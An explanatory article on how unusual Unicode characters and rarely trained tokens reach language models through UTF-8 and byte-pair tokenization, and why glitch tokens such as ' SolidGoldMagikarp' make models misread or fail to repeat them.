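# Unusual characters and rare tokens as sources of unpredictable language model behaviour

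## How does text reach a language model, and what makes a character or token unusual?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number. The model learns about a token from the training text that contains it. Most tokens appear there many times, but some hardly appear at all, and a model can make mistakes on those that a reader wouldn't expect from looking at the text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A model described a library of icons when a question contained the words "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when the question contained "fortawesome", which is a single token.

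The characters themselves can also cause problems. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of computer text, reserves more than 137,000 numbers for private use and never gives them a meaning. A model can learn about such a character only from how people used it in the training text, if anyone did.

Following a text through a model makes both problems easier to understand. The word "zing" followed by one private-use character, U+E200, is a text of five characters.

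### From characters to bytes

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen). The code points in the example are U+007A, U+0069, U+006E, U+0067 and U+E200. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard, allows 1,114,112 code points, from U+0000 to U+10FFFF. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808.

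Computers store text as bytes, each a value from 0 to 255 or two hexadecimal digits. The usual way of turning code points into bytes is UTF-8, which 98.5% of websites used in 2025 according to figures in Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. It spends between one and four bytes on a character. These are the patterns, as the Unicode Consortium defines them, with x for each bit of the code point:

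| Code points | Bits available | Byte pattern |
|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 7 | 0xxxxxxx |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 11 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 16 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 21 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |

The four letters of "zing" take one byte each: 7A 69 6E 67. U+E200 falls in the three-byte row. In binary, E200 is 1110 0010 0000 0000. The pattern splits these bits into 1110, 001000 and 000000, and inserting them gives 11101110 10001000 10000000, or EE 88 80. The whole text is seven bytes long.

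Some private-use characters have code points above U+FFFF and need four bytes in UTF-8, because the three-byte pattern holds only sixteen bits. U+F0000 needs twenty bits. The four-byte pattern holds twenty-one, so the encoder adds a leading zero and splits the bits into 011, 110000, 000000 and 000000, which gives the bytes F3 B0 80 80.

### Characters without a public meaning

The Unicode Consortium's *Private-Use Characters, Noncharacters & Sentinels FAQ* defines private-use characters as code points whose interpretation the standard leaves to private agreement among users. There are three ranges:

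- U+E000 to U+F8FF, with 6,400 code points
- U+F0000 to U+FFFFD, with 65,534
- U+100000 to U+10FFFD, with another 65,534

Unicode sets aside 137,468 code points for private use, about one in eight. People use them for rare East Asian characters missing from the standard, for invented scripts and for company logos. Two groups can choose the same code point for different characters. For example, the Unicode FAQ describes a Japanese text from an NEC system, in which a private-use code point may mean something entirely different on a Fujitsu machine. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard, rules out ever endorsing a standard meaning for any of these code points. Unlike "z", a code point such as U+E200 therefore has no general meaning for a model to learn, only the uses that particular groups have given it.

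Private-use characters are easy to confuse with unassigned code points and noncharacters. An unassigned code point has no character yet, but a later version of Unicode may give it one. For example, U+1F6D9 was unassigned until version 18.0 made it a lighthouse emoji. A noncharacter, such as U+FFFF, will never be assigned a character. Programs use the 66 noncharacters internally, for instance to mark a position in a string, whereas private-use characters are meant for exchange between people who have agreed on what the characters mean.

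Invisible characters have publicly documented functions but normally show nothing on screen. The zero width joiner (U+200D) connects the characters on either side of it where the font allows. A variation selector selects a variant of the character before it. Tag characters were originally meant to label text with its language. One of them, U+E0001, is easy to confuse with the unrelated private-use character U+E000. "Invisible" is a practical label that covers more than one of the Unicode Consortium's classes. Joiners and tags are format characters, while variation selectors are combining marks, the class that includes accents.

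### From bytes to tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The vocabulary starts as the individual bytes. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins them into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers want. It does not merge tokens across the spaces between words.

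Suppose the sample consists of "zinc" five times, "tin" four times and "gold" three times. The byte tokens take the numbers 0 to 255, so the first merged token is number 256.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | Sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 9 | in (256) | z·in·c, t·in, g·o·l·d |
| 2 | z + in | 5 | zin (257) | zin·c, t·in, g·o·l·d |
| 3 | zin + c | 5 | zinc (258) | zinc, t·in, g·o·l·d |
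| 4 | t + in | 4 | tin (259) | zinc, tin, g·o·l·d |

(At the second merge, "in" and "c" are neighbours equally often. The example takes whichever pair comes first.)

Tokens stay in the vocabulary even when later merges absorb them. After the fourth merge, neither "in" nor "zin" occurs in the sample, but both keep their numbers. A model trained on this sample therefore never receives token 257, "zin", during training. It can still receive that token later, if a user types "zing" followed by U+E200. The tokenizer splits the text into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them, which turns "zing" into z·in·g and then zin·g. No merge matches the bytes of U+E200, so they stay single. The full text becomes 257, 103, 238, 136, 128.

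Real vocabularies contain the same kind of leftover tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, contains "TheNitrome", which was left over from building the username "TheNitromeFan". Tang and colleagues found "rastructure", a step in building "Infrastructure", in Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

A tokenizer with a token for each of the 256 possible bytes can spell any input, including characters its designers did not anticipate. Firestone and colleagues distinguish two designs that use this property. Byte-level tokenizers, such as those of OpenAI since GPT-2 and of Llama 3, merge bytes without regard to character boundaries. Byte-fallback tokenizers, such as those of Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma, build tokens from whole characters and use single bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary.

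As a side effect, byte-level merging produces partial-character tokens, which hold only some of a character's bytes or bytes that straddle two characters. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer has a token for the bytes E0 A5 8D E0 A4. The first three bytes encode a Devanagari sign, and the last two begin another character.

A BPE tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, and the result is the text's canonical tokenization. Many other token sequences would decode to the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2, where "the" is normally token 1169, but token 83 ("t") followed by token 258 ("he") also decodes to "the". The canonical tokenization can look odd, as when GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" even though its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing".

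### From tokens to embeddings, and back out

Token numbers are only labels, so 257 is no closer in meaning to 256 than to 3. The model therefore starts by looking up each number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Llama 3.1's table has 128,256 rows, and Qwen3.8's has 248,320. Each row is a token's input embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The model works from this list and not from the token's spelling, so row 257 contains information about the letters z, i and n only if training put it there.

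The layers of the network then combine the rows into a new list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. To predict the next token the model needs a second table, the output embeddings, again with one row per vocabulary entry. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its output row with h, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

s_i = E_out,i · h

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

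p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The software that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The tokenizer turns the chosen token numbers back into bytes, and the bytes into characters. If the bytes do not form a valid character, most software shows the replacement character, U+FFFD, instead.

Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use a single table for both input and output, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. Llama and Mistral use two separate tables. Land and Bartolo point out that this difference affects rare tokens, because an output row is used in every prediction during training, whether or not its token is the right answer, while a separate input row is used only when its token appears in the text.

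### Rare tokens and rare characters

"Zing" plus U+E200 contains a rare token and a rare character, in different places. Token 257 consists of ordinary letters, so no filter that inspects characters would catch it. U+E200 is the rare character, but the tokenizer has no special entry for it and encodes it as three byte tokens.

Some of those byte tokens would appear often in a real model's training data. The logical sign ∀ is U+2200, or E2 88 80 in bytes, so it ends in the same two bytes as U+E200. Firestone and colleagues note that a tokenizer might split ∀ into two tokens, E2 88 and 80. How often 88 or 80 appears as a token by itself depends on the vocabulary, because common characters tend to have their own tokens. But in UTF-8 the byte EE can begin only the code points from U+E000 to U+EFFF, all of which are private-use. A token for EE alone therefore gets all its training from private-use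 characters, at least in well-formed text. Land and Bartolo make a similar observation about F4, which begins only code points in the last private-use range.

A rare character can thus reach the model as fairly familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order. Models often still perform well on such input. Zheng and colleagues gave chat models ordinary benchmark questions in randomly chosen non-canonical tokenizations, which the models had never received in training. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. This is only weak evidence that models handle private-use characters well, because the benchmark questions had a meaning to recover and U+E200 on its own has none.

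The two rarities can also coincide. Mistral's vocabulary has a token for the private-use character U+EFC0, and Land and Bartolo found it consistently among the least trained in Mistral's models. (They call the character unassigned. In the Consortium's terms it is assigned, to private use.)

### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred. Both terms concern the cause of misbehaviour. A "glitch token", such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", is one on which a model demonstrably misbehaves, though what counts as misbehaviour depends on the test. Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and they call it a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. Land and Bartolo write prompts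 that make repeating the token the obvious continuation, and count a failure when the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

The two terms differ in meaning, though many writers treat them as synonyms, which does no harm for the most notorious tokens. A token can fail Land and Bartolo's test without being under-trained. For example, Jamba, a model from the company AI21, has a marker that opens a text. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that training had included this marker, yet in their test the model gave it a probability of at most about one in a hundred million, probably because it belongs at the start of an input and is never the right output.

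Counting characters is a doubtful test for glitch tokens because the embedding lookup hides a token's spelling, so a model may miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles well. The choice of test also greatly affects the totals. In Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo tested the 2,540 most suspicious tokens and confirmed 556. Tang and colleagues ran their three tests on the whole vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as Llama 3 8B's, and labelled 22,026 tokens as glitches. The models and the coverage differ somewhat, but the tests probably explain most of the fortyfold gap, and many of those 22,026 tokens may well have been common in the training text.

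## How do rarely seen tokens get into a vocabulary, and then into prompts?

### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, were clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Tokens with related meanings mostly ended up together, but when the researchers looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.) As Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) recount in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a web search didn't explain the strings, so they asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

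To find more, they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they then gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird", by their own loose standard. Many of the other 241 were parts of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Six of the strange tokens came from the usernames of top-ten contributors to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post, according to Watkins in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow traced many of the other tokens to an online shop's inventory system, Minecraft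 logs and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons. Ten came from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program.

Their "possible, partial explanation" was that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on a more carefully chosen collection. A string could therefore be common enough in the scrape to get a token but hardly appear in training. The counting forum fits this explanation well. Reddit shows a username beside every post, so the name appeared 163,477 times, once for each post. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out that posts consisting of a single number are perfect candidates to exclude from training data.

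OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so outsiders can't check directly whether these tokens were excluded from it. The closest substitute is OpenWebText, an outside recreation. According to the forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" both have a count of zero in OpenWebText. But the same post describes exclusion as an unlikely explanation for most glitch tokens, and many of them have a simpler one.

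### Fragments left over from merging

A word fragment can be a rare token even if the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition", " practitioner" and " practitioners". The tokenizer encodes almost every occurrence of " practition" as part of one of the two complete words, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports only 13 examples of the fragment in OpenWebText, mostly misspellings and words broken across lines.

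Token numbers help to identify such fragments, because BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so BPE added "Fan" immediately after creating " TheNitrome". Because BPE always joins the most frequent pair, nearly every " TheNitrome" in the sample must have been followed by "Fan". The token for the complete name then replaced the fragment in all those places. The complete name is also rare, so either reason alone would have left " TheNitrome" under-trained.

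Land and Bartolo think the same process explains many under-trained partial-character tokens, which are left over from assembling complete characters.

### Tokens from a single document

BPE counts how often a pair occurs, even if all the occurrences come from one document. Land and Bartolo could show this with StarCoder2, a family of programming models, because its developers published the tokenizer's training text. Several very long tokens came from one document that repeated a piece of "Lorem ipsum" filler without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another document, full of encoded data, produced tokens such as "BjKPZFq". A file of solutions to a Wordle game, with the words sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a token relating to Swiss German. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any single document can add to a pair's count.

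GPT-2 probably has similar cases. Its vocabulary includes tokens for the garbled characters "ÃÂ" repeated two, four, eight or more times. BPE produces this doubling when it keeps joining a token to itself. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts 9,468 occurrences of the longest of these tokens in OpenWebText, all from old comments on archive.org. A token can therefore occur thousands of times but in only one kind of context.

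### Differences in formatting

The tokenizer and the model may also be trained on similar documents in different formats. Yi 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", and Land and Bartolo suspect that faulty processing of line breaks attached the "n" to the next word. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return (a character used to end lines in Windows files) appear untrained, although both characters are common in ordinary files. This suggests that OpenAI cleaned them out of the training text, though users' prompts may still contain them.

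Cohere's Command R model has several partial-character tokens related to the English flag emoji, which contains invisible tag characters. Land and Bartolo traced these tokens to an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia, which converted pictures of flags into emoji. They submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released, but developers may have trained other models on text from the older version.

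### Borrowed and enlarged vocabularies

Many developers start from someone else's vocabulary. Alibaba built Qwen1.5's vocabulary by adding about 50,000 tokens to the roughly 100,000 in GPT-4's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo tested the 2,966 most suspicious tokens in Qwen1.5 32B and confirmed 2,450 (83%). In Llama 3 8B, which adds 28,000 tokens to the same OpenAI vocabulary, they confirmed 22% of the tokens they tested.

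Qwen1.5 inherited some of its under-trained tokens from OpenAI's vocabulary, which Alibaba borrowed and extended. One is "useRalative", evidently part of a misspelt name in someone's code. A commenter on *SmartyHeaderCode*, a post about glitch tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath" at consecutive numbers in OpenAI's vocabulary, which suggests that the shorter two are fragments left over from building the longest. The under-trained tokens that Alibaba added include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that follow the rules of the script but never occur in normal text.

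Replacing a vocabulary can also remove glitch tokens. According to *SmartyHeaderCode*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common tokens, which GPT-4 handles without trouble. But " davidjl" is a single token in the new vocabulary too, and Willison records GPT-4 reading it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

### Tokens that ordinary text doesn't produce

Developers add some tokens by hand. Many vocabularies contain numbered placeholders so that someone can later fine-tune the model for a new purpose without changing the tokenizer. Until then, the placeholders stay untrained. Jamba has more than 1,500 untrained special tokens. GPT-J has 143 dummy entries, which its developers added because a table of 50,400 rows divides more conveniently than one of 50,257. Occasionally a reserved token is trained by accident. Land and Bartolo expected the marker for a hidden word to be untrained,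 but they found signs of training. They suspect that it appeared as plain text in programming guides and code repositories.

A vocabulary with all 256 bytes includes 13 that valid UTF-8 never uses. The bytes F5 to F7 would begin encodings of code points above U+10FFFF, where Unicode ends, and F8 to FF fit none of the UTF-8 patterns. The standard forbids C0 and C1 because they would begin two-byte encodings of characters that fit into one byte. Some models leave these 13 bytes out of their vocabularies. StarCoder2 also lacks F1, which is valid in UTF-8, and its tokenizer replaces F1 with the end-of-text marker.

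Other tokens look normal, but the tokenizer never produces them. Land and Bartolo call these tokens unreachable. Cohere added over 1,400 emoji tokens to Command R's vocabulary by hand, but turning one into text and tokenizing that text again gives different tokens. The embeddings of all these emoji tokens look untrained. Unreachable tokens often result from conflicts between two sets of rules. For example, Stability AI modified GPT-4's tokenizer for its StableLM2 models to split numbers into single digits, which left the old multi-digit tokens unused. Users can't trigger unreachable tokens by typing their text, so these tokens mainly waste space in the vocabulary.

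### A private-use character with its own token

U+EFC0, the private-use character in Mistral's vocabulary, has the UTF-8 bytes EE BF 80. Most private-use characters reach a Mistral model as three or four tokens, one per byte, but U+EFC0 arrives as a single token, so the model depends on whatever that token's row of the embedding table contains.

Land and Bartolo don't trace how U+EFC0 got into the vocabulary. Most likely, the tokenizer's sample contained some group's private use of the character, and the model's training text contained very little of it. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model derived from Mistral's, extends the same vocabulary and so inherited the token, which is confirmed as under-trained there too.

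### The same tokenizer with different training text

If training the tokenizer and the model on different text is a major cause of under-trained tokens, a tokenizer should leave few of them in a model trained on the tokenizer's own text, and more in a model trained on other text. Land and Bartolo's results can be used to check this because several developers used the same tokenizers. For each model, Land and Bartolo tested the 2% or so of the vocabulary whose embeddings looked most suspicious.

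| Tokenizer | Model | Model's training text | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same as the tokenizer's | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same as the tokenizer's | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Different | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Different | 200 of 999 |

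GPT-NeoX and OLMo have almost the same vocabulary, but 10 tokens fail in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. The explanation also fits the tokens that still fail in GPT-NeoX and Pythia. The published examples, "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", look like merge fragments, which remain even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. OLMo's failures also include a wide range of punctuation.

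The models also differed in weight decay, a training rule that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step. GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied it only to the embeddings in use at that step, whereas OLMo v1.7 applied it to all of them, so a rare token's embedding kept shrinking between appearances. Land and Bartolo think this choice may affect how severe the problem is. The tokenizer software also changed between versions, and there are over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks that OLMo's tokenizer no longer produces, although many of those tokens seem to have received training. Model size is a less likely explanation, because Pythia is about as small as OLMo and has nearly as few failures as GPT-NeoX.

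The GPT-2 group points the same way, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself is a confirmed failure in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. But an experiment by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, complicates the picture. They gave three models 85 strange tokens to repeat, each after three examples of correct repetition. GPT-2 XL succeeded with 43 and GPT-J with only 17, as a mismatch would predict. The smallest GPT-2 succeeded with only 18, even though OpenAI trained it on the same text as GPT-2 XL. (All three repeated at least 82 of 100 ordinary English words.)

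The comparison makes it likely that mismatched text matters a great deal, but it can't show how much of the gap between 10 and 178 comes from the text. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with the same tokenizer but a different collection of text each time.

### Chinese advertising and later cases

OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o in May 2024. Zeyi Yang soon reported in MIT Technology Review that it contained many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites, which experts blamed on poor data cleaning. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens among these phrases, including " 天天中彩票APP", which advertises an app for winning the lottery every day. The Reddit case was similar, but its tokens came from counting posts rather than spam.

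In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models with the same tokenizer. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the weights to calculate the length of each token's embedding (its distance from zero). About 936 embeddings were very short, which probably means that their tokens never occurred in training. Most of these were reserved tokens, but they also included the unused bytes F5 to FF and a five-byte sequence, BE B3 E9 97 A8. Finke suggests that the first two bytes of this sequence are a character in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, and the last three a character in UTF-8, which together mean "border gate". The token may therefore come from text that mixed the two encodings.

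The Chinese spam tokens had unusually long embeddings, which would be unexpected if they had never occurred in training. Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 of them, four times each. The models translated some correctly every time, so those phrases were almost certainly in the models' training text as well as the tokenizer's. They never translated others correctly. Finke infers that these were probably absent from the models' training text, although the result might have been the same if they had appeared a few times.

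Commenters on Finke's post objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, and that whether a short one indicates an unused token depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. The translation test avoids this problem because it relies on the models' answers.

GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer. When Finke asked it to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people". The two meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the word. Tang and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of glitch tokens in OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

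### How users meet these tokens by accident

Few people type " SolidGoldMagikarp" without having read about it, but a programmer may include "fortawesome" in a prompt without thinking about it, by copying an installation command or an error message into a chat. The string appears there because Font Awesome, a popular library of website icons, publishes its JavaScript packages under the name "@fortawesome". A reader who didn't know the package might not notice the mistake in the example from Tang and colleagues, because a fort-building game would have been a sensible answer to a different question.

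Whether a string is encoded as a single token can depend on the character before it. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the usual way of writing a Reddit username, into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The model therefore receives the token "GoldMagikarp" instead of the famous token for the full name.

Misspellings can also put fragment tokens into prompts. GPT-2's tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", although its vocabulary contains " practitioner". The tokenizer applies merges in the order it learned them, and it learned "err" long before " practitioner", so the "er" that would complete the word is already part of "err".

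Tang and colleagues also list product names, database fields and code identifiers as places where glitch tokens occur. The glitch tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 include "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate", both field names from the online shop, and "UCHIJ", which *Glitch Token Catalog* traced to Minecraft crash logs. A player who asked a GPT-3 model to explain such a log would have sent it that token. AI agents can also put rare tokens into prompts when they read files and web pages. If a model misreads a field name in that text, the error can pass into a database query or code before anyone sees it.

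## Why does a rarely seen token make a model behave unpredictably?

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each prediction leads to small corrections to its weights. A token that never occurs in the training data ends up with an input embedding that carries no information about it and an output embedding that keeps the model from writing it.

### The input embedding of an unseen token

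Training measures the error of each prediction as a loss:

L = −log p_t

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program calculates the gradient, which is how much L would change if each number in the model were slightly larger, and moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate, η, sets the step size.

In the small vocabulary built from "zinc", "tin" and "gold", "zin" is token 257. The model never looks up row 257 during training, so changing that row would not affect the loss L, and its gradient is exactly zero. The row therefore keeps its random initial values.

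Weight decay can still change it. In its usual form, each step multiplies every number by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After T steps the row has this length:

‖E_T‖ = (1 − ηλ)^T ‖E_0‖ ≈ e^(−ηλT) ‖E_0‖

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector's length by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of the starting length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If the rate fell in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over those steps, about 22% would remain.

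Real models fit this calculation. Land and Bartolo found that untrained tokens had input embeddings close to zero in OLMo v1.7, but not in the first version of OLMo, which used no weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, whose weight decay skips the embeddings of unused tokens, those embeddings stayed small but did not shrink to zero.

### The output embedding of an unseen token

The output embedding gets a correction at every prediction, because the softmax compares the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The gradient for token *i*'s output row is

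∂L/∂E_out,i = (p_i − y_i) h

where y_i is 1 if token *i* came next and 0 if it didn't. Training moves the row in the opposite direction, by η(y_i − p_i)h. The row of the token that came next moves towards h, which raises its score in similar contexts, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to its probability.

For an unseen token, y_i is always 0, so its row only moves away from the h vectors. Early in training, each token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has a probability of roughly 0.00002, so all the unused rows receive almost the same update. The h vectors of different contexts also share a component, and the updates add up along it, so the unused rows end up pointing in a similar direction.

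Land and Bartolo suggest that the model then uses this direction. If every h contains a fixed component pointing the opposite way, all the unused tokens get very low scores. A token that scores 20 below the leading candidate has a probability of at most about two in a billion, so in practice the model never writes it.

The gradient formula is ordinary calculus, but the fixed component is an inference, and Land and Bartolo call their account of the output side a working hypothesis. They have good evidence for the pattern it predicts. In OLMo v1.7, whose developers shared the token counts, the length of a token's input row and the direction of its output row both correlated strongly with how often the token had occurred.

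Tied embeddings complicate this, because each token's input and output embeddings are the same row. In GPT-2, training still changes an unseen token's row as an output embedding, and the model then uses the changed row when the token appears as input.

### Why the model misreads the string and can't repeat it

Suppose a user asks a model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The other words in the request are ordinary, so the model can recognise that it should repeat something. But the embedding row for the string contains no information about its letters or meaning.

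Sometimes the model behaves as if the token were missing. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?", using a token from the game Puzzle & Dragons. ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information. When asked to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?"

At other times the model behaves as if the token were a different word. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got words including "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". These are similar to "distribute", ChatGPT's answer when asked to repeat the token, so the misreading isn't specific to requests for repetition. Perhaps the token's embedding happens to lie closer to the embedding for "distribute" than to most others. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company hadn't released GPT-3's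 embeddings.

Some wrong answers look as if the model had a little training on the token rather than none. ChatGPT read " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and it read " Smartstocks" first as "Followers" and a few weeks later as "406". One commenter suggested that a model that had seen such usernames a few times on a counting forum might have learned only that they appear near numbers.

A model can also read a token correctly and still fail to write it. To repeat a token, the model has to give that token's output row the highest score, but training has taught it to give rarely seen tokens low scores. Rumbelow and Watkins listed " gmaxwell", a Bitcoin developer's username, among their strange tokens, yet text-davinci-003 associated it with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". GPT-5's Malayalam answer to the Abkhaz word for "population" may be a similar case.

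GPT-J can copy unfamiliar text when the tokens that make it up are common. It repeated all 100 of the random alphanumeric strings that Rumbelow and Watkins gave it, but only 17 of their 85 strange tokens. The tokenizer splits a random string into short, common tokens, which the model has had plenty of practice copying.

### Do these tokens cluster near the centre?

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins measured each token's distance from the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, and found many of the strange tokens unusually close to it. They had first suspected, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings. They said they had no good explanation for why the tokens were near the centroid, but wondered whether being close to it made a token hard to repeat.

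Their own measurements on three models count against that idea. " TheNitrome" is a typical example:

| Model | Embeddings | Distance of " TheNitrome" from the centre | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | Separate | 0.06 | 1.00 |

In GPT-2 XL, the strange tokens are among the farthest from the centre, and the closest are common ones such as " It", " That" and the full stop. GPT-2 XL repeated more of the strange tokens than the other two models, as Rumbelow and Watkins's idea would predict, but it still failed on about half of them, and closeness to the centre can't have caused those failures.

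The training-based explanation fits GPT-J well. Excluding dummy entries, the 28 tokens nearest the centre all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it. One would expect such similar distances if the tokens' rows had received no training and had all shrunk by the same factor.

It explains GPT-2 less completely. A commenter on the first post argued that the unused rows cluster there because of tied embeddings, since they get a strong push from the output side and none from the input side. This explains why the rows end up together, and perhaps why they are far from the centre in GPT-2 XL, but not why they are near the centre in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI trained on the same text. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different random values, but they didn't test this.

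The tokens' position near the centre does help to explain how they were discovered. In spaces with many dimensions, points near the overall centre tend to be close neighbours of many other points, an effect known as hubness. A search for the token nearest the middle of each cluster would therefore keep finding the same few tokens, regardless of why they were near the centre.

### Symptoms

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first large catalogue of what models do with such tokens. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Meta and others, whose three vocabularies contain 182,517 tokens in all. They used the three tests that Tang and colleagues later adopted (repeating, spelling and counting characters) and found 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers into five types:

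| Symptom | Task | Token | Answer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Repeat | wurden | werden | Llama 2 13B |
| Incapacity | Spell | Punctuation ending in a line break | The string you provided is empty | GPT-4 |
| Hallucinatory completion | Repeat | " davidjl" | justice | GPT-3.5 |
| Question repetition | Repeat | BundleOrNil | Of course! Here is the repeated string: | GPT-3.5 |
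| Random characters | Repeat | ]!= | ]=!= | GPT-4 |

Random characters were the most common symptom in the repetition task, ranging from 30% of the failures in Llama 2 7B to 80% in GPT-3.5. But Li and colleagues use this label only for tokens without letters, so the percentage mostly reflects how many punctuation tokens failed. They also classified every wrong character count as a hallucinatory completion. GPT-4 was the only model that refused or said it couldn't do a task. One of the strings it refused to repeat was a slur, which suggests that the refusal came from safety training rather than a lack of training on the token.

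Not all of these failures come from rarity. "Wurden", for instance, is an everyday German word. The two Llama 2 models have the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training text, so the same tokens should be rare in both. Yet they share only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about a third. If rarity were the main cause of failure in this test, the overlap should be much larger.

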